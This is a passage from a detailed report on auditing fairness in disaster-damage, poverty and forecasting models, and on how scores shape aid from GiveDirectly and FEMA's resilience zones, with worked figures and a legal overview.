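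The audit also left out 2,486 of the Houston area's block groups (82%), which were not in the training data, nearly all because they had no recorded requests. The researchers' maps show heavy flooding but few requests in three counties north of the city, and many vulnerable block groups with few or no requests. The audit could not count needs that people never posted as errors, and the researchers suggest estimating the need for rescue from indirect evidence.

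The choice of groups could also have hidden poor performance in the most vulnerable areas. The most vulnerable tenth of block groups makes up only about 13% of the "less advantaged" three-quarters, so errors there could have little effect on the ratio.

### What happens when an analyst removes race

For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on a well-known dataset of house values in 506 Boston-area census tracts, first published in 1978. One of its 13 inputs is calculated from the share of Black residents, and another combines low education with the share of men in labouring jobs. The researchers trained a model with both inputs, then removed them and trained it again. These are the ratios for race, where the advantaged group consists of tracts in which less than 3% of residents were Black:

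| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both inputs | 11.45 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Without them | 9.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Removing the race variable barely changed the independence ratio. This is because the remaining inputs on the local environment and infrastructure still indicated which tracts had Black residents, as almost any detailed description of a neighbourhood does in a segregated city.

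The researchers concluded that the model was still unfair. It did fail the standard of independence, but the ratios for separation and sufficiency ended well within their limit of 1.25. House values differed between the two groups of tracts, so an accurate model of those values could not have satisfied independence. Whether that failure matters depends on how the predictions are used. If a county protects the tracts with the most valuable houses, the link between race and predicted value is the problem, however accurate the predictions are. If it only wants to know whether the model misjudges some neighbourhoods more than others, separation and sufficiency are more informative.

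Low accuracy helped the Harvey model pass the independence test, which the Boston model failed partly because it was accurate. Auditors should therefore report accuracy next to every fairness ratio. Analysts who remove race from the inputs should still keep it in a separate file for audits.

### Regressing errors on who lives there

Sorting tracts into two groups discards information, because a tract with 26% renters may be in the same group as one with 90%. An auditor can instead use regression to estimate how a model's error changes with the make-up of an area.

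In *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) audited weekly forecasts of cases in 3,067 counties. The forecasts came from 36 teams and covered July 2020 to October 2022. The CDC used the hub's forecasts in its official communications.

Each forecast was a set of seven quantiles. A 0.9 quantile of 500, for example, means that the team saw a 90% chance of 500 cases or fewer. The auditors scored each quantile with the pinball loss, where τ is the quantile, f the forecast and y the reported number of cases:

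loss = τ(y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − τ)(f − y) if y is lower

If 600 cases occur, the 0.9 quantile of 500 gets a loss of 90. If 400 occur, the loss is only 10, because the team expected the number to be lower. The auditors averaged the seven losses, divided by the county's population and took the square root. Then they fitted this model:

ln(expected error) = constant + b₁ × Hispanic share + b₂ × Black share + b₃ × Asian share + controls

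The controls included age, health, state and the type of forecasting model. A second regression replaced the racial shares with a measure of how urban the county was.

| Comparison | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Hispanic instead of white residents | 1.216 |
| Black instead of white residents | 0.976 |
| Asian instead of white residents | 0.515 |
| Small or medium-sized metropolitan area instead of a large one | 1.027 |
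| Small town or rural county instead of a large metropolitan area | 1.065 |

The paper describes the first figure as a 21.6% increase in error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic share. That cannot be right, because an increase of 50 percentage points would then multiply the error by more than 17,000. The figures make sense if the share runs from 0 to 1, so that 1.216 is the ratio of the error in an entirely Hispanic county to the error in an entirely white one. On that reading, raising the Hispanic share from 10% to 50% increases the error by about 8% and the underlying loss by about 17%. The low figure for Asian residents is an extrapolation, since the median county is 0.7% Asian.

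The gap for Hispanic residents was largest for forecasts one week ahead (29.8%) and fell to 16.8% at four weeks. Planners sending out staff and supplies tend to rely on the shorter forecasts.

Some of the gap may have causes other than worse forecasting. The loss is per resident rather than per case, so a county with a larger outbreak tends to have a larger loss even if its percentage error is the same. Reported cases also depend on who could get a test, and according to the audit, Latino communities had less access to testing. The audit's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1.5 million forecast errors come from the same counties week after week. Each error also covers a whole county rather than just its Hispanic residents, whose cases most counties did not record separately.

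The audit left out Native Americans because they made up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties. An auditor could study them separately, using only the counties where many of them live.

Equal errors would not have made the forecasts accurate. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, a separate evaluation, reports that about two-thirds of the models were no more accurate than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

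### Comparing matched places

Weak models pull estimates towards the average, so they underestimate poverty in all poor areas. If an auditor finds that a model underestimates poverty in minority areas, the reason may be only that those areas are poor. The auditor can check this by matching minority areas with other areas that are equally poor and comparing the model's errors.

Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, used this method to audit maps of poverty in 525,255 Indian villages. Relief programmes sometimes use such maps where surveys are old or missing. The models estimated each village's poverty from its location and satellite measurements of its brightness at night. The researchers trained the models on 20 states and tested them on the rest, so that nearby villages would not appear in both sets.

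The researchers audited the maps for two groups that have long faced discrimination. Scheduled castes are communities that upper castes once treated as "untouchable", and scheduled tribes are indigenous communities. The researchers matched each village that had an above-median share of one group to the most similar village with a below-median share, based on latitude, longitude, actual poverty, electricity and population. Because the paired villages have nearly the same actual poverty, any consistent difference between their predictions violates separation.

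The models predicted poverty rates 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points higher for villages with more members of scheduled tribes than for their matches, and 0.3 to 0.4 points lower for villages with more members of scheduled castes. Aid based on these maps would tend to go to tribal villages ahead of other equally poor villages, and to pass over villages with many members of scheduled castes. An audit that combined both groups into one "marginalised" category might have found almost no error, because the errors would have partly cancelled out.

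Kondmann and Zhu suggest that tribal villages may have received less public investment and so have fewer lights than equally poor villages. Villages with many members of scheduled castes are more often near brighter, richer areas, whose light may spill over into the satellite's measurement. The researchers did not test either explanation.

These differences are small. The better model had an R² of 0.32, so its typical error for a single village was probably between 15 and 20 percentage points. That random error matters far more to one village than a bias of 0.4 points. The bias matters more for a national budget, because it doesn't cancel out across thousands of villages as random errors largely do.

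A county could use the same method after a flood. It could pair tracts with similar water depths, building types and inspected damage but different shares of renters, then check whether the model predicts less damage where more people rent.

### How boundaries change the verdict

The results of an audit that compares places depend on where the boundaries are drawn, just as tract averages do. Suppose a flood damages 80 homes, spread evenly over a town's four quarters. The model finds all 40 damaged homes in the western half and none of the 40 in the eastern half. Comparing west with east gives miss rates of 0% and 100%, but comparing north with south gives 50% for both, which makes the model look fair.

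Reviewing earlier research, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, report that developers can steer a model towards a wide range of fairness results under different boundaries without losing accuracy. An unscrupulous developer could exploit this, so a reviewer should fix the boundaries before seeing any results.

*Fairness by "Where"* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the map in many ways, calculating the variance of the model's performance between areas for each division, and averaging these variances. In the square town, the variance of the miss rates is 0.25 between west and east and 0 between north and south, so the average is 0.125. A model that missed half of the homes everywhere would score 0.

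This works well for satellite images, where every area contains about the same number of pixels, but homes are less evenly spread. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested the measure on two artificial maps with 10,000 outcomes each. On the fair map, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive. On the unfair map, the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The fair map scored worse (0.0522) than the unfair one (0.0431). It used real locations in Florida, so some areas contained only a few outcomes, and these were often nearly all positive or all negative by chance.

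### Scanning for clusters of errors

Sacharidis and colleagues recommend a scan instead, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. It works like this for damaged homes that a model missed:

1. Draw many overlapping areas of different sizes on the map.
2. For each area, calculate how much better the data fit two miss rates, one inside and one outside, than a single rate for the whole map. Note the highest score.
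3. Create 999 artificial maps in which the same homes have the same chance of being missed everywhere, and find the highest score on each.
4. Rank the real score among all 1,000. If it comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Suppose a model misses 300 of 1,000 damaged homes in a county, including 60 of the 100 in one valley. Separate miss rates of 60% inside the valley and 27% outside fit the data better than a single rate of 30%. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, 21.6. If no artificial map scores that high, chance is a poor explanation for the valley's high miss rate.

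The artificial maps have the same sparse areas as the real one, so the audit does not flag a hamlet where the model missed both of the only two homes. One sentence in the paper states the decision rule backwards, which could mislead anyone writing their own software. The correct rule is that a low p-value is evidence of unfairness.

The researchers tried the scan on a model that classified Los Angeles crime reports as serious or less serious. It recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city, but 51% in one part of Hollywood that had almost 3,000 of them. They also scanned 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America from 2021, located by census tract. Out of 5,000 grid squares, 59 had approval rates that differed significantly from the rest of the country.

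Such a scan shows where outcomes differ, but not why they differ or whether anyone has been treated unfairly. Mortgage approvals may vary with applicants' incomes, and a flood model should predict more damage near a river. Scanning the model's errors avoids some of this difficulty, because a nearby river is a good reason to predict more damage but does not justify missing damage that occurred. The auditor still has to compare a cluster's residents with those elsewhere. Saxena, Horn and colleagues, in *Position*, warn against treating location as a neutral technical detail when it is correlated with race and national origin.

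Scans usually locate people by where they live, but *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) extends the method to the places people move through.

### Deciding how much difference is fair

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of legitimate clusters. Before looking at the outcomes, a regulator states which people are comparable and how much geographic variation a fair system could show. The auditor then simulates fair outcomes for the actual population and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large compared with the simulations. The paper gives flood insurance as a case where location is a legitimate factor, because houses in deserts and rainy areas face different risks.

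They tested this on simulated cities, where they knew which systems were fair. A sound audit should wrongly flag about 5% of the fair ones:

| Type of audit | Fair systems flagged as unfair |
|---|---|
| Treats all geographic clustering as suspicious | 15.9% |
| Uses a threshold from another population | Up to 21.0% |
| Calibrates the threshold on the local population | 3.4% to 6.2% |

The Harvey audit's limit of 1.25 was also a fixed number that nobody had calibrated for Houston. A locally calibrated audit rarely flags a fair system as unfair, but in the main comparison it detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, compared with 27.4% for the version with the borrowed threshold.

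The method also needs data on individuals and their locations, which planners with only tract averages do not have. They can still use its main idea by writing down, before running the audit, which differences they would accept.

### Correcting a model by changing the weights

Once an audit finds unfair errors, an analyst can retrain the model so that mistakes count for more in areas where it is less accurate. The method of Xie and colleagues does this automatically. After each round of training, a program measures the model's accuracy in every area and compares it with a target. The further an area falls below the target, the more it counts in the next round, while areas at or above the target don't count at all. The program also keeps changing the boundaries between areas, so the model can't become fair under only one set of boundaries.

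They tested this on a model that identifies crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley. Accuracy is the F1 score, from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Typical gap between an area and the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 0.057 |
| Reweighted, with one fixed set of boundaries | 0.542 to 0.576 | 0.056 |
| Reweighted, with changing boundaries | 0.573 | 0.046 |

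The full method reduced the gap by about a fifth without reducing overall accuracy. When the method used a fixed set of boundaries, the improvement mostly disappeared on other maps. A disaster agency that corrects its model for council districts may therefore leave the gaps between school districts or flood basins unchanged.

Reweighting assumes that the records are equally good everywhere. Crop maps fit this assumption better than disaster records do, because fields in poor areas get labels in the same way as fields elsewhere. If a flooded tract has no insurance claims, tripling its weight trains the model more strongly to predict that nothing happened there. An agency has to correct for missing reports before it changes the weights.

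### Adversarial training and flood aid in Bangladesh

Adversarial training is meant to stop a model from using information about a group, even indirectly. *Toward Equitable Recovery*, a December 2025 study, used it in a model of economic damage from the 2022 floods in Bangladesh, which affected 7.2 million people. The model predicts damage in upazilas, which are subdivisions of districts, from data such as poverty, housing quality, flood depth and damaged roads.

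The model first condenses these data into a short list of numbers. One part of it predicts damage from the list, while another part, the adversary, tries to guess the district from the same list. Training adjusts the list to help the first part and hinder the second, by minimising:

total loss = error in predicted damage − λ × error in guessing the district

A higher λ puts more emphasis on hiding the district. The study chose λ = 1:

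| λ | R² | Average error | Largest gap between districts' average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 0.811 | $2.64 million | $6.54 million |
| 0.5 | 0.796 | $2.78 million | $4.87 million |
| 1 | 0.784 | $2.89 million | $3.82 million |
| 2 | 0.761 | $3.14 million | $3.54 million |

The gap between districts fell by 41.6%, while R² fell by only 0.027. Predictions also improved in some of the worst-hit places. In Sunamganj, where water covered 94% of the district, the average error fell from $3.89 million to $2.73 million. In a priority ranking that combined predicted damage with a vulnerability score, one poor upazila there rose from 14th to 6th.

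The correction increased the average error outside the Haor, the wetland region that includes Sunamganj, by 36%, from $2.12 million to $2.89 million. The study calls this intentional redistribution. A minister might accept that trade-off, but residents outside the Haor could object that the model became less accurate for them without an equal gain overall.

A smaller gap between districts' average predictions is also a questionable goal, because it is a form of independence and the floods did not damage districts equally. Sunamganj suffered $159.6 million of the $405.5 million in total damage. A model that predicted the same average for every district would score perfectly but be useless for deciding where to send aid. An analyst can aim for separation instead by also giving the adversary the actual damage, so that training removes only the differences that damage does not explain.

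The data are too limited and inconsistent to support the study's conclusions. The study covers 87 upazilas, with only 17 in the test set. Most of the 11 districts therefore have only one or two test cases, so a single unusual upazila could create or remove a gap in error. Multiplying the average damage of $8.14 million by 87 gives $708 million, far more than the official total that the study says its data match. According to the study, the official source provides damage by district, but the study does not explain how it obtained figures for upazilas. After the correction, the results table shows a $0.67 million difference in error between the Haor and other areas, while the text gives both the same error.

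The study also says the method bases aid on need instead of on how aid was allocated in the past. But the model learned from recorded damage, not from past aid, so the results cannot show that it corrected a bias in how officials had distributed aid. If the damage records left out remote areas, which the study acknowledges is possible, adversarial training would not supply the missing data.

### Using different thresholds for different groups

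The simplest correction leaves the model alone and changes the score at which a tract gets a flag. In the example with 200 tracts, the county could lower the cut-off for high-vulnerability tracts. Suppose this adds 20 flags, 8 of them right. If the county has crews for only 50 visits, it could instead move five visits from low-vulnerability tracts to high-vulnerability ones. Suppose that 3 of the 5 tracts it adds are damaged, and so are 3 of the 5 it drops:

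| | One cut-off | Lower cut-off for high-vulnerability tracts | Five visits moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Damaged tracts found | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Miss rate, high / low vulnerability | 40% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 33% / 35% |
| Flags that are right, high / low vulnerability | 80% / 80% | 64% / 80% | 77% / 87% |

Moving five visits nearly equalises the miss rates without reducing the number of damaged tracts found. This works because the tracts near the two cut-offs are equally likely to be damaged. If only one of the five added tracts were damaged, the county would find two fewer damaged tracts in total.

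Separate thresholds may treat two tracts with the same predicted chance of damage differently because they belong to different groups. Mihunov and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe this as a source of unfairness. A threshold that depends on race would also be an explicit racial preference, which carries legal risk. The county has a better justification if it lowers the threshold for a reason connected to the errors, such as few insurance policies or poor phone coverage.

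These corrections probably won't reach the ten damaged tracts that nobody reported. A model trained on similar records would probably give them low scores, so even a lower cut-off might leave them out. The county can look for them by inspecting a random half of the 70 high-vulnerability tracts without a flag. On average, inspectors would find five of the ten. Doubling that gives an estimate of ten unrecorded tracts, which raises the miss rate from 40% to 52%.

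## Using the scores to place aid and projects

A model that passes its audit still only scores places. Someone then has to decide how many places get help, who in them is eligible and how those people sign up, and each decision can leave out people whose need the model predicted correctly.

### Hurricane cash through a food-stamp app

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, used aerial images and small-area poverty data to choose where to send aid in 2022, after back-to-back hurricanes in Puerto Rico and Florida. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) describes the process:

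1. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, supplied aerial photographs from before and after the storm.
2. People labelled about 500 buildings as damaged or undamaged, using signs such as stripped roof shingles and debris. SKAI, a Google model developed with the UN's World Food Programme, used these labels to predict damage to hundreds of thousands of other buildings.
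3. Delphi, a mapping tool that Google staff helped to build, overlaid the damage on government figures for income and food-stamp use in each block group. GiveDirectly then chose areas by damage, poverty rate and population.
4. Propel, a company whose app lets people check their food-stamp balance, invited its users in those areas to enrol. This took about three minutes and required no further proof of need.
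5. GiveDirectly paid each household $700, in most cases within a day of enrolment.

In total, 4,748 households received over $3.3 million. In 2017, GiveDirectly's staff enrolled survivors of hurricanes Harvey and Maria in person and took seven months to find and pay 6,363 recipients. The charity describes the new method as six times faster. The comparison is rough because the storms were different, but faster enrolment and damage assessment explain much of the gain. Enrolment used to take about 25 minutes, and visiting homes block by block to assess damage would have taken weeks instead of hours.

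The people running Delphi still have to decide which places to prioritize. According to Freethink's *Getting disaster relief to the people who need it most*, they can give poverty more weight than damage, or list only places where at least half of all properties are damaged. Under the second rule, a block group with 150 damaged homes out of 300 qualifies, but one with 380 out of 800 does not.

SKAI's damage maps seem reasonably accurate compared with other image analysis. UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, compared SKAI-based maps of Jamaica with analysts' assessments and got similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. But analysts who work from overhead images can also miss flooding inside a house with an intact roof. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, an October 2026 review, reports that SKAI's approach, which learns from a few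 labelled buildings and many unlabelled ones, has persistent biases that this kind of training cannot remove on its own.

### Who gets an invitation

Most of the people this process misses drop out after the damage model has run. Suppose the chosen areas contain 1,000 low-income households with damaged homes, and assume that 80% of them receive food stamps. *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene* (Angueira, 2024) reports that the Propel app serves 5 million of the 22 million households enrolled in food stamps.

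| Step | Households remaining |
|---|---|
| Low-income households with damaged homes in the chosen areas | 1,000 |
| Receive food stamps (80%) | 800 |
| Use the app (5/22 of those) | About 180 |

About 820 households get no invitation, even though the model found their neighbourhoods. A perfect damage model would not change this. A different assumption about food stamps would make little difference, because the app would reach only about 230 households even if all 1,000 received them. The real figure depends on how many people use the app locally, which may differ from the national average.

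The national figures are also out of date. More than 5 million people have lost food stamps (officially called SNAP) since July 2025, according to *A giving campaign to help people who have lost SNAP benefits* (Gore, 2026). A family that loses its benefits is no less poor, but it may stop using an app for checking them.

GiveDirectly says its method left out some of the most vulnerable survivors, including people without smartphones or with other technological barriers, and undocumented people, who do not use the app because they are ineligible for most government benefits. Many undocumented households cannot get FEMA's cash aid either, so the method misses some of the people with the fewest alternatives. Dustin Palmer, who runs GiveDirectly's US programmes, told CBS News that the charity was comfortable with the trade-off because speed matters most in a disaster (*AI helps organization send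 poorest households impacted by Helene and Milton $1,000*).

Money can also go to people who suffered little damage. The method selects areas rather than homes, so a food-stamp recipient whose house is undamaged may get an invitation if the neighbours lost their roofs.

### Later rounds and an outside evaluation

GiveDirectly used the same approach after Hurricane Helene in 2024 and the Texas floods of July 2025, with some changes:

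| Round | Households paid | Amount each | Who could enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helene, October–December 2024 | 1,462 in North Carolina | $1,000 | App users in block groups with heavy damage |
| Helene, June 2025 | 639 | $2,200 | App users in five rural counties |
| Texas floods, from July 2025 | 578 | $2,400 | App users in areas with high damage and poverty |

GiveDirectly sent its first Helene payments three days after the invitations but four weeks after the storm. In Texas, it sent its first payments on July 11, a week after the floods began, according to its *Cash Relief for Texas Flood Survivors*. Budgets limited all these rounds. By late October 2024, the charity had raised $1.2 million for survivors of Helene and Hurricane Milton, enough for at most 1,200 payments of $1,000. By then, FEMA had paid emergency cash to more than 693,000 households in the affected states.

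*Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both Helene rounds for the charity. Some residents had no electricity for up to 45 days, so they had trouble using an app. Others thought the offer was a scam, although many trusted it because they already knew the app.

The second round addressed some of these problems. GiveDirectly trained about 20 community health workers to help people enrol in person, and it opened enrolment to whole counties instead of selected block groups. Including whole counties removed the risk that a badly damaged home would fall outside a chosen block group, but it made targeting less precise. About 20% of the second-round recipients who answered the final survey said they lived in Burke County, which was not one of the five counties. The evaluators suspect that the charity's emphasis on speed may have led to mistakes.

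Among recipients who answered the final survey, 97% in the first round and everyone in the second were satisfied with the programme. Only 21% of first-round recipients responded. The researchers surveyed only people who had received money, so the results cannot show how many equally poor households the programme missed. Measuring that would require a survey of randomly chosen damaged homes, whether or not anyone there had the app.

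Cut-offs can exclude people even when an organisation has household data. In November 2025, when a government shutdown delayed food stamps, GiveDirectly and Propel sent $50 to each of 246,990 families. Only households of three or more that regularly received the maximum benefit qualified, about 20% of Propel's app users, according to GiveDirectly's *SNAP relief payments are complete, but you can still donate*, so a mother with one child and no income was ineligible. GiveDirectly chose this rule to avoid slow verification, and there was a good case for a simple rule when each payment was $50.

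### The federal resilience zones

Cut-offs matter more when they determine where governments build. A 2022 law told FEMA to designate Community Disaster Resilience Zones, high-risk tracts that would get priority for money to protect them. FEMA chose the first 483 in September 2023. Brookings' *A new federal disaster resilience policy is overlooking many Black and Latino* communities, a study from a Washington research institute, describes the rule:

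1. Select tracts whose National Risk Index (NRI) scores are among the 50 highest in the country or in the top 1% of their state.
2. Remove those that the White House's screening tool did not classify as disadvantaged, unless that would leave the state without a zone.

The second step can only remove tracts. If a very poor tract has cheap houses, its low expected losses in dollars may keep its NRI score too low to pass the first step. The score accounts for social vulnerability, but dollar losses affect it much more.

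Independence Heights in Houston, the first Texas municipality incorporated by African Americans, shows how this can happen. The screening tool classified all four of its tracts as disadvantaged and put two of them above the 96th percentile for flood risk, but none became a zone. In the mid-20th century, planners built a highway through the neighbourhood, which disrupted its drainage and made floods worse. The highway and other planning decisions also lowered property values, which reduced the dollar losses that the NRI counts.

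Brookings found that only 10.5% of the zones had a Black majority and 12.6% a Latino majority. It contrasts these figures with the shares of Black-majority and Latino-majority tracts that are disadvantaged, 77% and 81%. That comparison is misleading, because one pair of percentages describes the zones and the other describes the tracts where each group is a majority. A better comparison uses the same group of tracts throughout:

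| | Share with a Black majority |
|---|---|
| All tracts | About 8.5% |
| Tracts that the screening tool classified as disadvantaged | About 18% |
| Resilience zones | 10.5% |

The first two figures are estimates from Brookings' count of 6,206 Black-majority tracts and the tool's total of about 27,000 disadvantaged tracts. They support Brookings' conclusion, though the gap between them is much smaller than the one between 77% and 10.5%. They also explain why Emmanuel and colleagues could find Black renters overrepresented in the zones, which have a larger share of Black residents than the country as a whole but a smaller share than disadvantaged areas.

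Disadvantaged areas are also an imperfect standard. The zones are meant for places at high risk from natural hazards, and some poor tracts face little danger from floods or fires. The law also requires at least one zone in every state, which shifts some zones away from the most vulnerable places. To isolate the effect of property values, an analyst would need to compare disadvantaged tracts that face similar physical hazards and see whether those with cheaper homes were less likely to become zones.

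### What has become of the zones

FEMA added 284 zones in tribal areas and US territories in January 2025, bringing the total to 767 (FEMA, 2025). Within about two months, it removed the public map of the zones from its website. *FEMA Removed Data on Community Vulnerability to Climate Change* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) notes that the law requires public information on hazard risk and that archived copies of the zone data exist.

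The zones' main practical benefit comes through Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a FEMA programme that funds protection against future disasters. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending BRIC. Twenty states sued, and in December a judge ruled the termination unlawful. After a further court order in March 2026, FEMA offered $1 billion in new grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

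In that round, the federal government could still pay up to 90% of the cost of projects in or benefiting a zone, instead of the usual 75%, according to HDR's *FY 2024 and FY 2025 FEMA Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* summary. A 90% federal share would cut the local share of a $2 million drainage project from $500,000 to $200,000.

A zone gets this benefit only if a government applies for a grant and wins one. The 2026 round required at least a conceptual design for construction projects, which is hard for a town without an engineer to produce. From 2020 to 2023, applicants asked for $15.7 billion when FEMA had $4.8 billion to offer. Even winning did not guarantee prompt payment. By March 2026, FEMA had formally committed only 22% of the money for the projects it had selected in those years.

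Miao, Davlasheridze and Reilly, in *Assessing social equity of federal disaster aid distribution*, found that across about 3,000 counties, programmes that fund state and local governments gave more to counties with better socioeconomic conditions, while programmes for individuals gave more to poorer and more vulnerable counties. They link the difference to complex applications and the share of costs that local governments must pay. Their result for individual aid is consistent with FEMA's finding that poorer survivors were less likely to get crucial help, because a poor county can receive more aid in total while its poorest residents still miss out.

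FEMA will need a different rule for future designations because the screening tool it used in the second step no longer exists. If FEMA only drops that step, property values will influence the choice even more. It could instead select disadvantaged tracts first, using a measure that is still available, and then rank them by the share of their property value at risk.

### What the remedies cost

No single change fixes all of these problems, and each has a price:

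| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers instead of one cut-off | Nearly equal places get everything or nothing | Some places get less than before |
| Household or parcel data | Averages hide need | Collection, matching and loss of privacy |
| Open applications beside targeting | People outside the app or the chosen area | Staff time and checks for fraud |
| Appeals | Wrong scores and wrong refusals | Staff time, and confident people appeal more |
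| Local review | The data omit something that residents know | Delay and possible favouritism |
| Published records | Nobody can see who was missed | Record-keeping and the risk of identifying people |

**Tiers.** Suppose a county has $10 million for its highest-scoring tracts. With one cut-off, it could give $1 million each to the top ten and nothing to the eleventh. With two tiers, it could give $1 million each to the top five and $500,000 each to the next ten. The eleventh tract would then get $500,000, but the sixth to tenth would each lose half their money. Tiers work for cash or home repairs but work badly for a project such as a $1 million pumping station, which is useless unless fully funded. California softens its cut-off differently, by accepting scores from more than one version of its index.

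Emergency managers in St. Charles Parish, Louisiana, complained that tract data worked poorly in large, thinly populated tracts. A team there built a recovery index that adds the home value, zoning and flood zone of each parcel (a single piece of property in a local government's records), as the University of Michigan's *Social Vulnerability Assessments for Equitable Prioritization of Resources* describes. But the index still takes its figures for poverty, age, disability and language from tracts, so it cannot distinguish between neighbours on these measures. It also treats a valuable home as a sign of security, which makes little sense for a tenant.

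Suppose the charity takes open applications and enrols in person 200 of the 820 households without an invitation in the earlier example. At 25 minutes each, this takes about 83 hours of staff time, plus travel and outreach. Paying these households $1,000 each costs $200,000, so the payments are likely to be the larger expense. If the charity can afford only 180 payments in total, open applications will change who gets help but not how many people do. The charity could reserve perhaps a third of the payments for people without the app, but then 60 app users who would have been paid within days would get nothing.

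People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. FEMA notifies applicants it refuses, but people outside GiveDirectly's chosen areas never see an alert. An agency that selects areas should therefore publish the list and let any resident send photographs of damage in a place it left out. It should also set a deadline for answering appeals, because some of the Helene survivors whom Hamilton and colleagues interviewed had sent FEMA one document after another and heard nothing for months. Better-off residents may still appeal more often, as the owners of expensive homes did in Cook County. The agency can offset this by also checking a random sample of places where nobody appealed.

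The Association of State Floodplain Managers criticised the resilience zones for overlooking underserved communities, and its director argues in *Community Disaster Resilient Zones Designations Spark Questions, Concerns* that state and local knowledge is critical to any such programme. But local discretion can also make the choice less fair. Brookings points to Opportunity Zones, a 2017 programme of tax breaks for investment in poor areas, in which governors proposed the tracts. Studies found that governors tended to favour places that voted for their own party or were already gentrifying. Reviewers should therefore have to give written reasons for each change, and the agency could limit how many places they may add or remove.

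The federal government did not collect information on projects in the more than 8,700 Opportunity Zones, which made it hard to tell who had benefited. For disaster cash, the useful figures to publish are the estimated number of damaged low-income households in each area and how many of them the programme invited, enrolled and paid. Comparing these stages would show whether people missed out because of the map, the app or the budget. In small areas, the agency may have to combine tracts so that nobody can identify a recipient.

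For emergency cash, I would use the app but also set aside some of the money for open applications, because the largest known loss occurs at enrolment. For construction projects, help with applications is likely to do more good than a more detailed score.

### What federal law requires

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, requires FEMA and the organisations that distribute its aid to act equitably and impartially. It forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, age, disability, English proficiency or economic status. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids anyone who receives federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. A campaign funded entirely by private donations generally falls outside both laws.

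The law is less clear when a neutral rule has unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. For example, a state might score flood projects by the share of an applicant's residents who would benefit. A project that protects all 500 residents of a village would then outscore one that protects 10,000 people in a city of 2 million. If the city has more Black residents, they lose out even though no one considered race. In 2022 the federal housing department found that Texas had discriminated by using a similar criterion to distribute money after Hurricane Harvey.

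The federal government has since retreated from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that December the Justice Department removed them from its own Title VI regulations. Other departments have their own regulations, so a county should check the current rules of whichever agency funds it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The Fair Housing Act may still matter for home repairs and buyouts, because the Court ruled in 2015 that it covers disparate impact, and an executive order cannot overturn that ruling.

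Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but it is difficult to prove. A challenger generally has to show that officials chose a formula because it passes over Black neighbourhoods, not just that they knew it did. Correcting the formula by race is also legally risky, as the dispute over race in the SVI shows. It is safer to change the part of the formula that causes the gap, such as its dependence on property values.

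Federal policy on AI adds duties for agencies such as FEMA. A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet its minimum requirements:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects, including on civil rights, and whether its data are suitable
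- monitor its performance and train the people who operate it
- keep human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate
- consult users and the public.

Agencies can waive some of these requirements. The memorandum also dropped an explicit instruction from 2024 to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, so an agency could test a system's overall accuracy without comparing its errors across neighbourhoods.

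A damage model that largely determined who received FEMA aid would probably count as high-impact. The NRI helped decide which tracts became resilience zones, but it probably would not count as AI because it follows a fixed formula instead of learning from data. The memorandum does not bind counties or charities, but a county that buys a damage model can write the same requirements into the contract and also require a comparison of how much damage the model misses in rich and poor tracts.
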